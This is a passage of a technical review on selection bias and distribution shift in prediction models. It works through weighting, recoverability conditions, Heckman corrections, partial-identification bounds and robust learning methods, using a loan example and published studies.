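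Outside data revealed a bias of this kind in research on hormone therapy. Early analyses of the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative suggested that combined hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease and stroke, but the project's randomized trial found that it increased the risk (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*). Many women in the observational study had started treatment before they enrolled, and those who had an early heart attack or stroke were less likely to enter the treated group. Demirel and colleagues developed a method for distinguishing such selection from other sources of bias, but it also needs randomized trial data.

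### How often y given x changes

Researchers who have labels from both populations can measure how often the covariate shift assumption fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using five collections of US census and traffic data and mostly comparing data from different states or cities.

They split each model's loss of accuracy into a part caused by different inputs and a part caused by a different relation between y and x. They weighted source and target examples so that both had the same mix of inputs, with most weight on inputs common in both. Any remaining difference in accuracy must come from a change in y given x. Weights on x are therefore useful for diagnosing this problem, even though they cannot correct it.

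In 87.2% of 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, a change in the distribution of y given x accounted for over half of the drop. The table shows four of the study's comparisons.

| Task | Source and target | Loss of accuracy | Share due to y given x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
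| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income | Mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift themselves by changing the mix of ages, so it was designed to be a covariate shift.

The 87.2% applies only to pairs with large losses, and many of these pairs share a source, so it does not estimate how often the covariate shift assumption fails in general. The comparisons are also between places and years, not between people selected from one population and those left out. They still show that covariate shift is a poor default assumption for data of this kind. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a revised version of the paper, Liu and colleagues add that methods designed to be robust did no better overall than ordinary ones.

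They suspect that missing variables are the main cause. For example, income depends on local economic conditions, which a person's census record does not contain. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which studies 7,650 pairs of places, gives the same explanation. Both papers expect the problem to be rarer for images, because people label the same picture similarly wherever it comes from. That argument does not cover medical images whose labels come from a later test or the patient's outcome.

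Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, found a more encouraging pattern in 680 studies from two projects that had repeated the same experiments at 65 sites. Adjusting for differences in recorded variables often did not make the sites' results agree. But the shift that remained after adjustment was often no stronger than the shift in the recorded variables, so researchers could use the recorded shift to help decide how wide to make their uncertainty intervals. This pattern is not guaranteed. In the loan example, Group B's share changes only from 50% of borrowers to 47% of the records, while the default rate falls from 20% to 11%.

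### Weights that do work

The full weight P(s=1)/P(s=1|x, y) still removes the bias. When the lender's records depend on both group and outcome, they contain 69% of all borrowers, so the correct weights are 0.69/0.8 ≈ 0.86 for repayers, 0.69/0.4 ≈ 1.73 for group A's defaulters and 0.69/0.2 = 3.45 for group B's. These weights give default rates of exactly 10% for group A and 30% for group B. A lender that knows how many bad loans it passed on from each group can compute them, but most analysts don't have this information.

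Often selection cannot respond to the outcome itself, because the outcome has not happened yet. It responds instead to something that affects the outcome. Demirel and colleagues derive the size of the resulting bias for a hidden yes-or-no variable that applies to half of the people with a given x. In a simplified notation, let r₁ and r₀ be the outcome rates with and without the hidden trait, and π₁ and π₀ the selection probabilities. The rate among the selected minus the true rate is

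(r₁ − r₀) · (π₁ − π₀) / (2 · (π₁ + π₀)).

Suppose that half of a bank's applicants have debts to other lenders, which the loan officer hears about but does not record. Applicants with these debts would default 40% of the time and the others 10%, so the true default rate is 25%. If the officer approves 30% of those with debts and 90% of the others, only 17.5% of the approved applicants default. The bias is 0.3 × (−0.6)/2.4 = −0.075, or −7.5 percentage points, where 0.3 is the difference between the two groups' default rates and −0.6 is the difference between their approval rates. It disappears if either difference is zero, which happens when the debts affect only the outcome or only the officer's decision.

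If the bank had recorded the debts of all applicants, it could weight approved applicants with debts by 1/0.3 and approved applicants without debts by 1/0.9, and recover the rate of 25%. The predictive model need not use the debts as an input. Let c be the recorded cause of selection. If s and y are independent given x and c, Zadrozny's theorem applies with the pair (x, c) in place of x. The weight is P(s=1)/P(s=1|x, c), while the loss still depends only on h(x) and y. This is useful when c is known for past cases but will not be known when the model is used.

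### Selective labels in heart testing

Selective labels are labels that exist only for cases someone chose to test or approve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies them in models that predict blocked heart arteries from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm a blockage by catheterization, an invasive test that most patients never have.

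Some forms of the disease leave clear signs on the ECG and others may leave none. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the invasive test only because something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, worries the doctor. Tested patients with normal ECGs can therefore be sicker than untested patients with normal ECGs, and a model trained on the tested patients may learn that a normal ECG is a sign of disease.

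A simulation by Schubert and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. The ECG signal x ranges from 0 to 1. Visible disease becomes more common as x rises, but invisible disease affects about 32% of patients at every x. A clinical sign c is present in 90% of patients with invisible disease and 10% of patients without it. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. They test 5% of patients without the sign at x = 0, rising to 90% at x = 1.

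These probabilities imply the following rates of disease.

| ECG signal | All patients | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (x = 0) | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Highest (x = 1) | 56% | 56% | 56% |

A model that perfectly learns the tested patients' risk will rank untested patients in the wrong order. The researchers measured ranking quality with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

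They trained models on the tested patients in four ways. The weights were the odds of not being tested, because the target was the untested patients. The table gives averages over ten simulated data sets, each with 30,000 training patients, of whom about 18,800 were tested. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Training | AUROC among the untested | Brier score |
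|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights based on x | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| True weights based on x and c | 0.638 | 0.183 |
| No weights, visible disease as the only label | 0.638 | 0.214 |

Weighting on x changed nothing, as the proof implies for a flexible model. Including the true cause of selection in the weights restored a useful ranking, although the model still used only x to make predictions. Training on visible disease alone gave an equally good ranking without weights, but it requires labels that distinguish visible from invisible disease. Its probabilities are less accurate because they leave out the invisible cases.

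The researchers found a similar reversal in real patients, although they did not try the weights on them. They trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone catheterization, to predict which would receive a stent or bypass. Among such patients, the AUROC was between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, the same scores predicted deaths and other serious heart events within 30 days worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.381 and 0.478.

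Selection may not fully explain this reversal, because the outcome also changed. Nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries, and serious heart events can have other causes.

The researchers also trained models on a Chinese data set in which every patient had undergone catheterization. Models for heart attacks that show clearly on an ECG ranked the untested American patients fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.7. A model for unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, had an AUROC of 0.310. But the Chinese data counted heart attack patients as not having unstable angina, so this model probably learned to give low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack. The unstable angina model also did worse than chance at predicting serious heart events among catheterized patients, with an AUROC of 0.402.

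### Which variables have to be recorded

Whether a recorded variable is enough depends on how it relates to selection and the outcome. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) uses causal diagrams to decide this. Each diagram includes the selection variable s and has an arrow from each cause to its effect.

They call q(y|x) recoverable if any two models that fit the diagram and produce the same distribution of selected data also have the same q(y|x). They prove that q(y|x) is recoverable from the selected data alone if and only if the diagram implies that s and y are independent given x. Otherwise, two models can fit the diagram and produce the same distribution of selected data but have different q(y|x), so neither more selected data nor a better algorithm can recover q(y|x) without further assumptions.

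Label-shift weights work in the loan example despite the theorem because the lender also had the group shares for all borrowers. Even without those shares, selection on the outcome alone preserves the odds ratio, as in King and Zeng's data on wars. The odds of default are 3.86 times as high in group B as in group A, both among all borrowers and in the records. A lender that only wants to rank the groups by risk therefore needs no correction. But if the records contain only 20% of group B's defaulters, the recorded ratio falls to 1.93.

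Selection can cause bias even when it does not depend on anything that directly affects the outcome. Suppose that age affects both who joins a training programme and who answers a later survey about earnings. Motivation, which nobody records, affects both who joins and how much people earn. Age has no effect on earnings. If older people rarely join, those who do are unusually motivated. Age is therefore related to motivation, and so to earnings, among participants. A survey answered mostly by older participants then gives a biased estimate of participants' earnings.

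Recording age solves this problem. Bareinboim and colleagues show that if s and y are independent given x and some recorded variables c, then

q(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, c) · q(c|x),

where the sum runs over the values of c. The selected data supply p(y|x, c), and data from the whole population supply q(c|x). In the example with hidden debts, this gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. The formula needs no selection probabilities, and c does not have to include every direct cause of selection, as long as it makes s and y independent given x. A single check of the diagram shows whether the available variables contain a suitable set. Drawing the diagram requires knowledge of how the data arose, however, which Bareinboim and colleagues admit is demanding.

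*Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) gives conditions for estimating a treatment's effect when some variables influence both the treatment and the outcome.

### Modelling the selection instead

These impossibility results assume nothing about the shape of the distributions. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) applies them to Heckman's problem of women's wages and concludes that the bias cannot be removed without stronger assumptions about functional form, such as those in Heckman's correction.

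Classifiers need a different version of it, because their outcomes are not continuous. Mai, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, start from a method by the econometrician William Greene, in which one unobserved normal variable ε affects both the label and selection. Given ε, the label and selection are independent, so

P(y, s=1 | x, z) = ∫ P(y|x, ε) · P(s=1|z, ε) · φ(ε) dε,

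where z again stands for the variables that affect selection. The analyst approximates the integral with random draws of ε. Mai and colleagues add predicted labels for the unlabelled examples and report more accurate classifiers on real data. But these labels come from a classifier trained on the labelled examples. In the loan example, such a classifier would give the missing borrowers default rates of 5.3% and 17.6%, which are much too low.

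Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, combined Heckman's correction with neural networks and compared it with weighting. The first experiment used simulated data with one input x, evenly spread between −3 and 3, and the outcome

y = sin(1.5x) + 0.5x + ε,

where the noise ε had a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of selection fell from about 95% to 5% as x rose. It also depended on an instrument z, a recorded variable that affects selection but not the outcome, and on an unrecorded error u, whose correlation with ε Howe varied from 0 to 0.9. Each data set had 2,000 examples, half of them selected, and Howe repeated each setting eight times.

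Howe measured what share of outcomes fell inside intervals meant to contain 90% of them, where no more than 30% of examples were selected. Ordinary training worked well when the correlation was 0. The table shows results for a correlation of 0.9, with the instrument available.

| Method | Share of outcomes inside the intervals | Average bias of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 64.4% | 0.441 |
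| Weights from the exact P(s=1 given x and z) | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman's two-step correction | 88.9% | 0.002 |

Weighting made the predictions worse because the weights depended on z as well as x. Of two selected examples with the same x, the one with the lower z needed a higher u to be selected, so its noise is higher on average, and it also gets the larger weight. At an x where 20% of examples are selected, Heckman's formula implies a bias of about 0.45 without weights and 0.78 with them. Weights based on x alone would have left the bias at 0.45. Including another recorded cause of selection in the weights can therefore increase the bias if selection still depends on the outcome given the variables used in the weights.

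Zadrozny argued that if selection depends partly on unrecorded variables, assuming it depends only on the recorded ones is still more realistic than assuming no selection. But Howe's result shows that the more realistic assumption can lead to worse predictions.

Without the instrument, the bias returned. The two-step method had a bias of 0.778, and its intervals contained only 40.3% of outcomes. Fitting both equations together by maximum likelihood gave a bias of 0.582, yet its intervals contained 84.7% of outcomes. Coverage was this high only because the five networks behind each prediction gave very different results, which made the intervals very wide. Good coverage alone therefore doesn't show that the correction has worked.

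The simulation favours Heckman's correction, because Howe generated the data with the normal errors and valid instrument that the method assumes. Howe also used real data on house prices and wine quality, but created the selection and the instrument artificially. With a correlation of 0.8, the two-step method had the lowest calibration error in the rarely selected regions, apart from a model trained on the complete data. On house prices its error was 0.051, compared with 0.201 without weights and 0.235 with the exact weights. On wine quality, where the noise is not normal, the gain was smaller, with errors of 0.138, 0.223 and 0.252 respectively.

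Howe suggests that an instrument could be the sensor, site or annotator that produced an example, or deliberate randomness in data collection. Deliberate randomness is the safest choice because a hospital site, for example, may also affect patients' outcomes.

Howe also applied the correction to public tables of machine learning results, where researchers choose which benchmarks to report and no instrument is available. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation between the errors was at its limit of 1 or −1, which indicates that the data could not determine it.

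## Bounding the error when selection is only partly known

When selection depends on the outcome or on something nobody recorded, many default rates fit the lender's data equally well. The lender can report the range of these rates instead of picking one, then narrow the range using what it knows about selection.

### Worst-case bounds

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, started from an identity that splits the average outcome at x into a part the data supply and a part they don't:

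E_q[y|x] = E_p[y|x] · P(s=1|x) + E[y|x, s=0] · P(s=0|x).

Only E[y|x, s=0], the average outcome among the people left out, is unknown. If y always lies between two known limits, so does this average. Substituting the lower and upper limits for it gives lower and upper bounds on E_q[y|x]. If y is 0 or 1, the gap between the bounds equals the share of people left out.

The lender in the loan example lost 560 of its 2,000 files and recorded 160 defaults. If all 560 borrowers in the lost files repaid, the overall default rate is 160/2,000 = 8%. If they all defaulted, it is 720/2,000 = 36%. This range contains the true rate of 20% and requires no assumption about selection. More data of the same kind would not narrow it, because the lender would still lose 28% of its files.

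Manski applied the bound to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them six months later. Of those 64, 21 had a home, so the share of all 106 men who had a home was between 20% and 59%. They found 14 of the 31 women, and the range was 10% to 65%. The men's share minus the women's could be anything from −45 to +50 percentage points, so the data do not show whether men or women were more likely to leave homelessness.

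The bound on an average applies only when the outcome has known limits. Log wages have no obvious upper limit, and a few very high wages among the missing could raise the average by any amount. Manski points out that the share of people who earn less than a given wage can still be bounded, because it is the average of a yes-or-no outcome.

A model's error rate is also such an average, so a classifier that errs on 10% of the recorded loans errs on between 7.2% and 35.2% of all loans. Comparisons between models can be more precise, because two classifiers that make the same prediction for a lost borrower are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on only 50 of the 560 lost borrowers, those borrowers can change the difference between their error rates by at most 2.5 percentage points. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026)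 derives bounds on both a single model's performance and the difference between models, for models that predict survival times when some patients leave the study early. The paper calls a model robustly best if the model beats every competitor whatever happened to those patients.

### Sensitivity models

The upper worst-case bound assumes that every borrower with a missing outcome defaulted, which few lenders would believe. A sensitivity model excludes such extremes by limiting how much selection can depend on unrecorded variables.

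Suppose that, within each group, the chances of recording a repayer and a defaulter differ by at most a factor of 2. Selection multiplies the odds of default by the ratio of these chances, so the true odds lie between half and twice the recorded odds. Group A has 40 defaults and 720 repaid loans on record, so its true default rate is between 2.7% and 10%. Group B has 120 defaults and 560 repaid loans, so its rate is between 9.7% and 30%. The overall rate is therefore between about 6% and 20%.

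The lender can raise the lower end because it has already recorded 40 defaulters in group A, and a rate of 2.7% would mean only 27. Combining the factor with the worst-case bounds gives a range of 8% to 20%.

| Largest factor allowed | Range from the factor alone | Range combined with the worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 1.5 | 8.0% to 16.0% | 8.3% to 16.0% |
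| 2 | 6.2% to 20.0% | 8.0% to 20.0% |
| 3 | 4.2% to 26.7% | 8.0% to 26.7% |
| 5 | 2.6% to 36.7% | 8.0% to 32.9% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 8.0% to 36.0% |

The true rate of 20% is the upper limit of the range for a factor of 2, because the lender recorded 80% of repayers and 40% of defaulters. If the lender had assumed a factor of 1.5, its range would have excluded the true rate, and it could not have detected the mistake from its data. In the variant where the lender keeps only 20% of group B's defaulters, the factor in that group is 4. Assuming a factor of 2 would then give a range of 5% to 14%, well below the true 20%.

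Much of the work on sensitivity models concerns treatment effects, where selection means who received a treatment. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) describes two common versions. Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model compares the odds of treatment given all relevant variables with the odds given only the recorded ones. Paul Rosenbaum's model compares the odds of treatment for two people with the same recorded variables. For selection into group A's records, the facts that give a factor of 2 above give 4.75 on Tan's scale and 6 on Rosenbaum's. An analyst therefore cannot take a value that seems reasonable in one model and use it in another.

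### Choosing the limit

The lender's data do not determine the factor, so someone has to choose it and defend the choice. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, argue that it is hard to judge how unrecorded information affected the past decisions of judges, doctors or managers. It is harder still when several people decided in turn. For example, a researcher may understand how a bank chose whom to offer a loan, but not why some applicants declined.

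Another way to bound the error is to assume a range for the difference in default rates between unselected and selected people with the same x. In the loan example, the estimate is 11.5% if there is no difference. Because 28% of the files are missing, the estimate rises by 2.8 points for every 10 points by which the default rate of borrowers whose files are missing exceeds that of recorded borrowers in the same group. A debt collector may find this difference easier to judge than a ratio of selection probabilities.

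Outside data can also justify a limit. One source is a proxy outcome available for everyone, such as default on other credit products. Another is the random assignment of cases to decision makers. Suppose a strict loan officer approves 50% of applicants, of whom 10% default, while a lenient one approves 90%, of whom 20% default. The worst-case bounds on the default rate are 5% to 55% for the strict officer's applicants and 18% to 28% for the lenient officer's. Random assignment makes the two groups of applicants alike, so the rate for both must lie between 18% and 28%.

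An analyst can also avoid choosing a limit by reporting the breakdown point, the smallest departure from selection on observables that would overturn a conclusion. The lender's claim that fewer than 15% of its borrowers default, for example, holds for any factor up to about 1.4, and readers can decide whether a larger factor is plausible. This is useful when the person choosing the factor has an interest in the answer, since a lender that wants to look safe will prefer a small one.

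Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. When unrecorded causes of selection were ignored, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how strong those causes would have to be for this gap in accuracy to disappear. They also found that different assumptions led to sizeable differences in which applicants a model rated as risky.

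### A classifier for the worst possible labels

Worst-case reasoning can also guide training. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) keeps the covariate shift assumption but addresses a different unknown, the labels of target inputs that rarely occur in the source.

One approach treats training as a game between two players. The first chooses the predicted probabilities ŷ(y|x) to minimize the logarithmic loss on the target, and the second then chooses the true label probabilities to maximize it. The second player's choice must agree with certain source averages, such as the average of each input among the positive examples multiplied by the fraction of source examples that are positive.

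The solution is the most uncertain classifier that matches these averages. More precisely, it maximizes the entropy of the predicted labels, averaged over the target inputs. Let f(x, y) be the list of features whose source averages must match, and let θ be the multipliers that enforce the match. Setting the derivative with respect to ŷ(y|x) to zero gives

q(x) · log ŷ(y|x) = p(x) · θ · f(x, y) + a term that does not depend on y.

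Dividing by q(x) and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

ŷ(y|x) = exp(θ · f(x, y) / w(x)) / Σ exp(θ · f(x, y') / w(x)),

where the sum runs over all labels y'. This is logistic regression with the log-odds divided by the importance weight. A prediction of 90% at w(x) = 1 becomes 55.5% at w(x) = 10 and 98.8% at w(x) = 0.5. Where the source has no examples at all, the classifier gives every label the same probability, so the method does not require overlap.

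Predictions are uncertain in regions with hardly any source examples because labels there have almost no effect on the source averages. The second player can therefore choose those labels freely, and the safest reply is to assign them equal probabilities. Ordinary importance weighting gives the few source examples in such a region large weights and often makes confident predictions from them. Liu and Ziebart show that importance weighting is the special case of their method where the analyst assumes that the weighted source averages hold in the target.

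They tested the classifier on four standard data sets, drawing 50 biased training samples from each. The loss uses base-2 logarithms, so a classifier that always predicts 50% has a loss of 1. The robust classifier's average loss was below 1 on all four data sets. Ordinary and weighted logistic regression had losses significantly above 1 on three of them, even with heavy regularization, but both beat the robust classifier on the fourth.

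The method needs unlabelled target inputs to estimate w(x). Its answer can be no more informative than a coin toss. It also does not protect against selection that depends on the outcome, because the source averages are then wrong for the target.

### Learning from a biased sample

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, dropped the covariate shift assumption. In their model, the recorded variables can affect selection in any way, but the remaining dependence on the outcome has a limit Γ of at least 1:

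1/Γ ≤ P(s=1|x, y) / P(s=1|x) ≤ Γ.

By Bayes' rule, q(y|x) is therefore between 1/Γ and Γ times p(y|x). The aim is to find the model with the lowest worst-case risk over all q(y|x) in that range.

For a given model and a continuous outcome, the worst case at each x gives weight Γ to the outcomes with the highest losses and weight 1/Γ to the rest. The weights must average 1, so the share of outcomes with the high weight is 1/(Γ + 1). With Γ = 2, the worst third of outcomes count double and the others count half.

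The cutoff between the two sets depends on x and on the model, so both have to be learned together. Sahoo and colleagues use a result by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev to turn this into ordinary training with a new loss:

ℓ/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) · a(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) · max(ℓ − a(x), 0).

Here ℓ is the usual loss and a(x) is a second function, trained alongside the model. The average of this loss is lowest when a fraction 1/(Γ + 1) of the losses at x exceed a(x). At that point, the terms with a(x) cancel and leave the worst-case weighted loss. In practice, one neural network learns the predictions and another learns a(x).

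A flexible model needs no importance weights on x, because its prediction at each x can be set separately to minimize the worst-case loss there. For a restricted model, such as a straight line, the analyst multiplies the new loss by w(x), for the same reason that Shimodaira's misspecified line needed weights.

In the loan example, defaulters in group A had a 40% chance of being on record, compared with 76% for the whole group, so Γ is 1.9. With a yes-or-no outcome and squared loss, the robust prediction is the allowed probability closest to 50%. That is 10% for group A and 33.5% for group B, much closer to the true default rates of 10% and 30% than the recorded rates of 5.3% and 17.6% are. But if the lender had lost repayers instead, the true rates would be below the recorded ones, and the robust predictions would still move up, away from the true rates.

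Sahoo and colleagues also show why the limit should apply separately at each x. If it covers selection on x and y together, the worst-case distribution can shift weight to the inputs with the largest errors. In their example with two values of x, this left the prediction for one of them unchanged at every Γ, although selection could have biased both.

The first test of the method used hospital records of 19,571 intensive care patients and made selection depend on length of stay, the outcome being predicted. As Γ rose from 2 to 16, the error grew on data like the training sample and fell on the original population.

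In the second test, which used real surveys, Sahoo and colleagues trained models to predict a score for anxiety and depression. The training data came from a 2021 online US survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%, and the test data came from a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. Moderate values of Γ lowered the loss on the telephone survey, but larger values raised it again. Finding that turning point required labels from the telephone survey. The test scores were also partly estimates, because Sahoo and colleagues had to convert them from a different question about mental health.

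### Bounding the risk when some causes are known

Sometimes the analyst has good population data on a few causes of selection, such as age and income, but not on others. For this case, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, derive an upper bound on a fixed model's target risk. The bound does not require the analyst to choose a factor.

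Let c be the causes whose joint distribution in the target is known, and c' the remaining causes, which only the source data record. The bound is

R_q(h) ≤ E_p[ w(c) · m(x, y, c) · ℓ(h(x), y) ],

where w(c) = q(c)/p(c)

and m(x, y, c) = max p(x, y|c, c') / p(x, y|c), with the maximum over all values of c'.

The first factor is an ordinary importance weight, and the second replaces a weight that the analyst cannot compute. If c and c' together account for selection, then p(x, y|c, c') is the same in the source and the target. The target probability q(x, y|c) is an average of these values over c' with unknown weights, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

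The proof also requires overlap and a nonnegative loss. Finding c' requires the target mean and variance of every candidate variable. The method fits a selection model whose weights make the source match these means and variances, and keeps the variables whose coefficients are clearly different from zero. The outcome cannot be one of the remaining causes of selection, so the bound does not cover a lender whose selection depends directly on default.

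The bound can be loose, as in the earlier bank example, where applicants with debts to other lenders default 40% of the time and others 10%. Suppose the bank now records the debts of approved applicants and treats them as the remaining cause. A model that predicts repayment for everyone has a true error rate of 25%, but the bound is 40%, which would be its error rate if every applicant had debts.

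With other losses, the bound can exceed the risk in any possible population. For example, a model might give everyone a 17.5% chance of default, which is the rate among approved applicants. Its logarithmic loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.58 for all applicants and would be 0.81 if all had debts, but the bound is 0.87. The bound is higher because the formula combines the 40% chance of default for applicants with debts and the 90% chance of repayment for those without, which add up to 130%.

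Liu and colleagues tested the bound on synthetic data and on data from 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, simulating the selection in both. They looked for prediction tasks where selection made a noticeable difference. The table shows the average difference between each method's estimate and the true target loss, and how often the estimate was at least as high as the true loss, allowing for a small shortfall. Raking is a survey method that adjusts weights until the sample matches known population totals.

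| Method | Difference, synthetic | High enough, synthetic | Difference, All of Us | High enough, All of Us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bound | +0.06 | 90% | +0.06 | 97% |
| Weights from the known causes | −0.03 | 29% | −0.01 | 82% |
| Raking | −0.01 | 50% | −0.01 | 79% |

The comparison favours the bound because the other methods are designed to estimate the true loss, not to exceed it. Their average errors on All of Us were smaller than the bound's, but a hospital deciding whether a model is safe may care more about avoiding underestimates. In 95% of the All of Us tests, the bound was no more than 0.17 above the true loss.

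The bound also failed in 10% of the synthetic tests, even when Liu and colleagues supplied the true causes. Small samples and strong selection can leave some combinations of variables with no source examples, and the estimate may then be too low. One check they suggest is the design effect, the factor by which weighting reduces the effective sample size. It averaged about 26 for the bound on All of Us.

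A test with real selection used MIMIC-IV, which holds records from one US hospital, as the source and All of Us as the target. For models of high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound came close to the true increase in loss and did much better than the alternatives. For hospital deaths, the bound predicted an increase, but the true figure is unknown.

### Covariate shift and selective labels together

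Ulichney and Coston also evaluate a fixed model before a hospital uses it, but they produce a single estimate instead of a range. They assume selection on observables and use a doubly robust estimator, which combines their two weights with a model that predicts the loss.

They tested this on US intensive care records, training a model at one hospital and evaluating it for three others with different patients. When they simulated the outcomes and the selection, their estimator had the least bias at all three. Methods that corrected only one of the two problems could be badly wrong.

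A later experiment used real laboratory tests, whose results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them. Correcting only for selection gave a clearly lower estimate of the model's error than correcting for both problems, for low blood oxygen at one hospital and for a marker of heart trouble at two. Nobody knows what the tests would have found in the other patients, so this experiment cannot show which estimate was right.

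The method needs unlabelled patients from the new hospital and records of everything that affected both testing and the outcome. In a further simulation, Ulichney and Coston let an unrecorded variable affect both. The bias of every estimator they tried, including their own, increased as that variable's effect grew stronger. The confidence intervals account only for sampling error, so with more data they would narrow around the wrong value.
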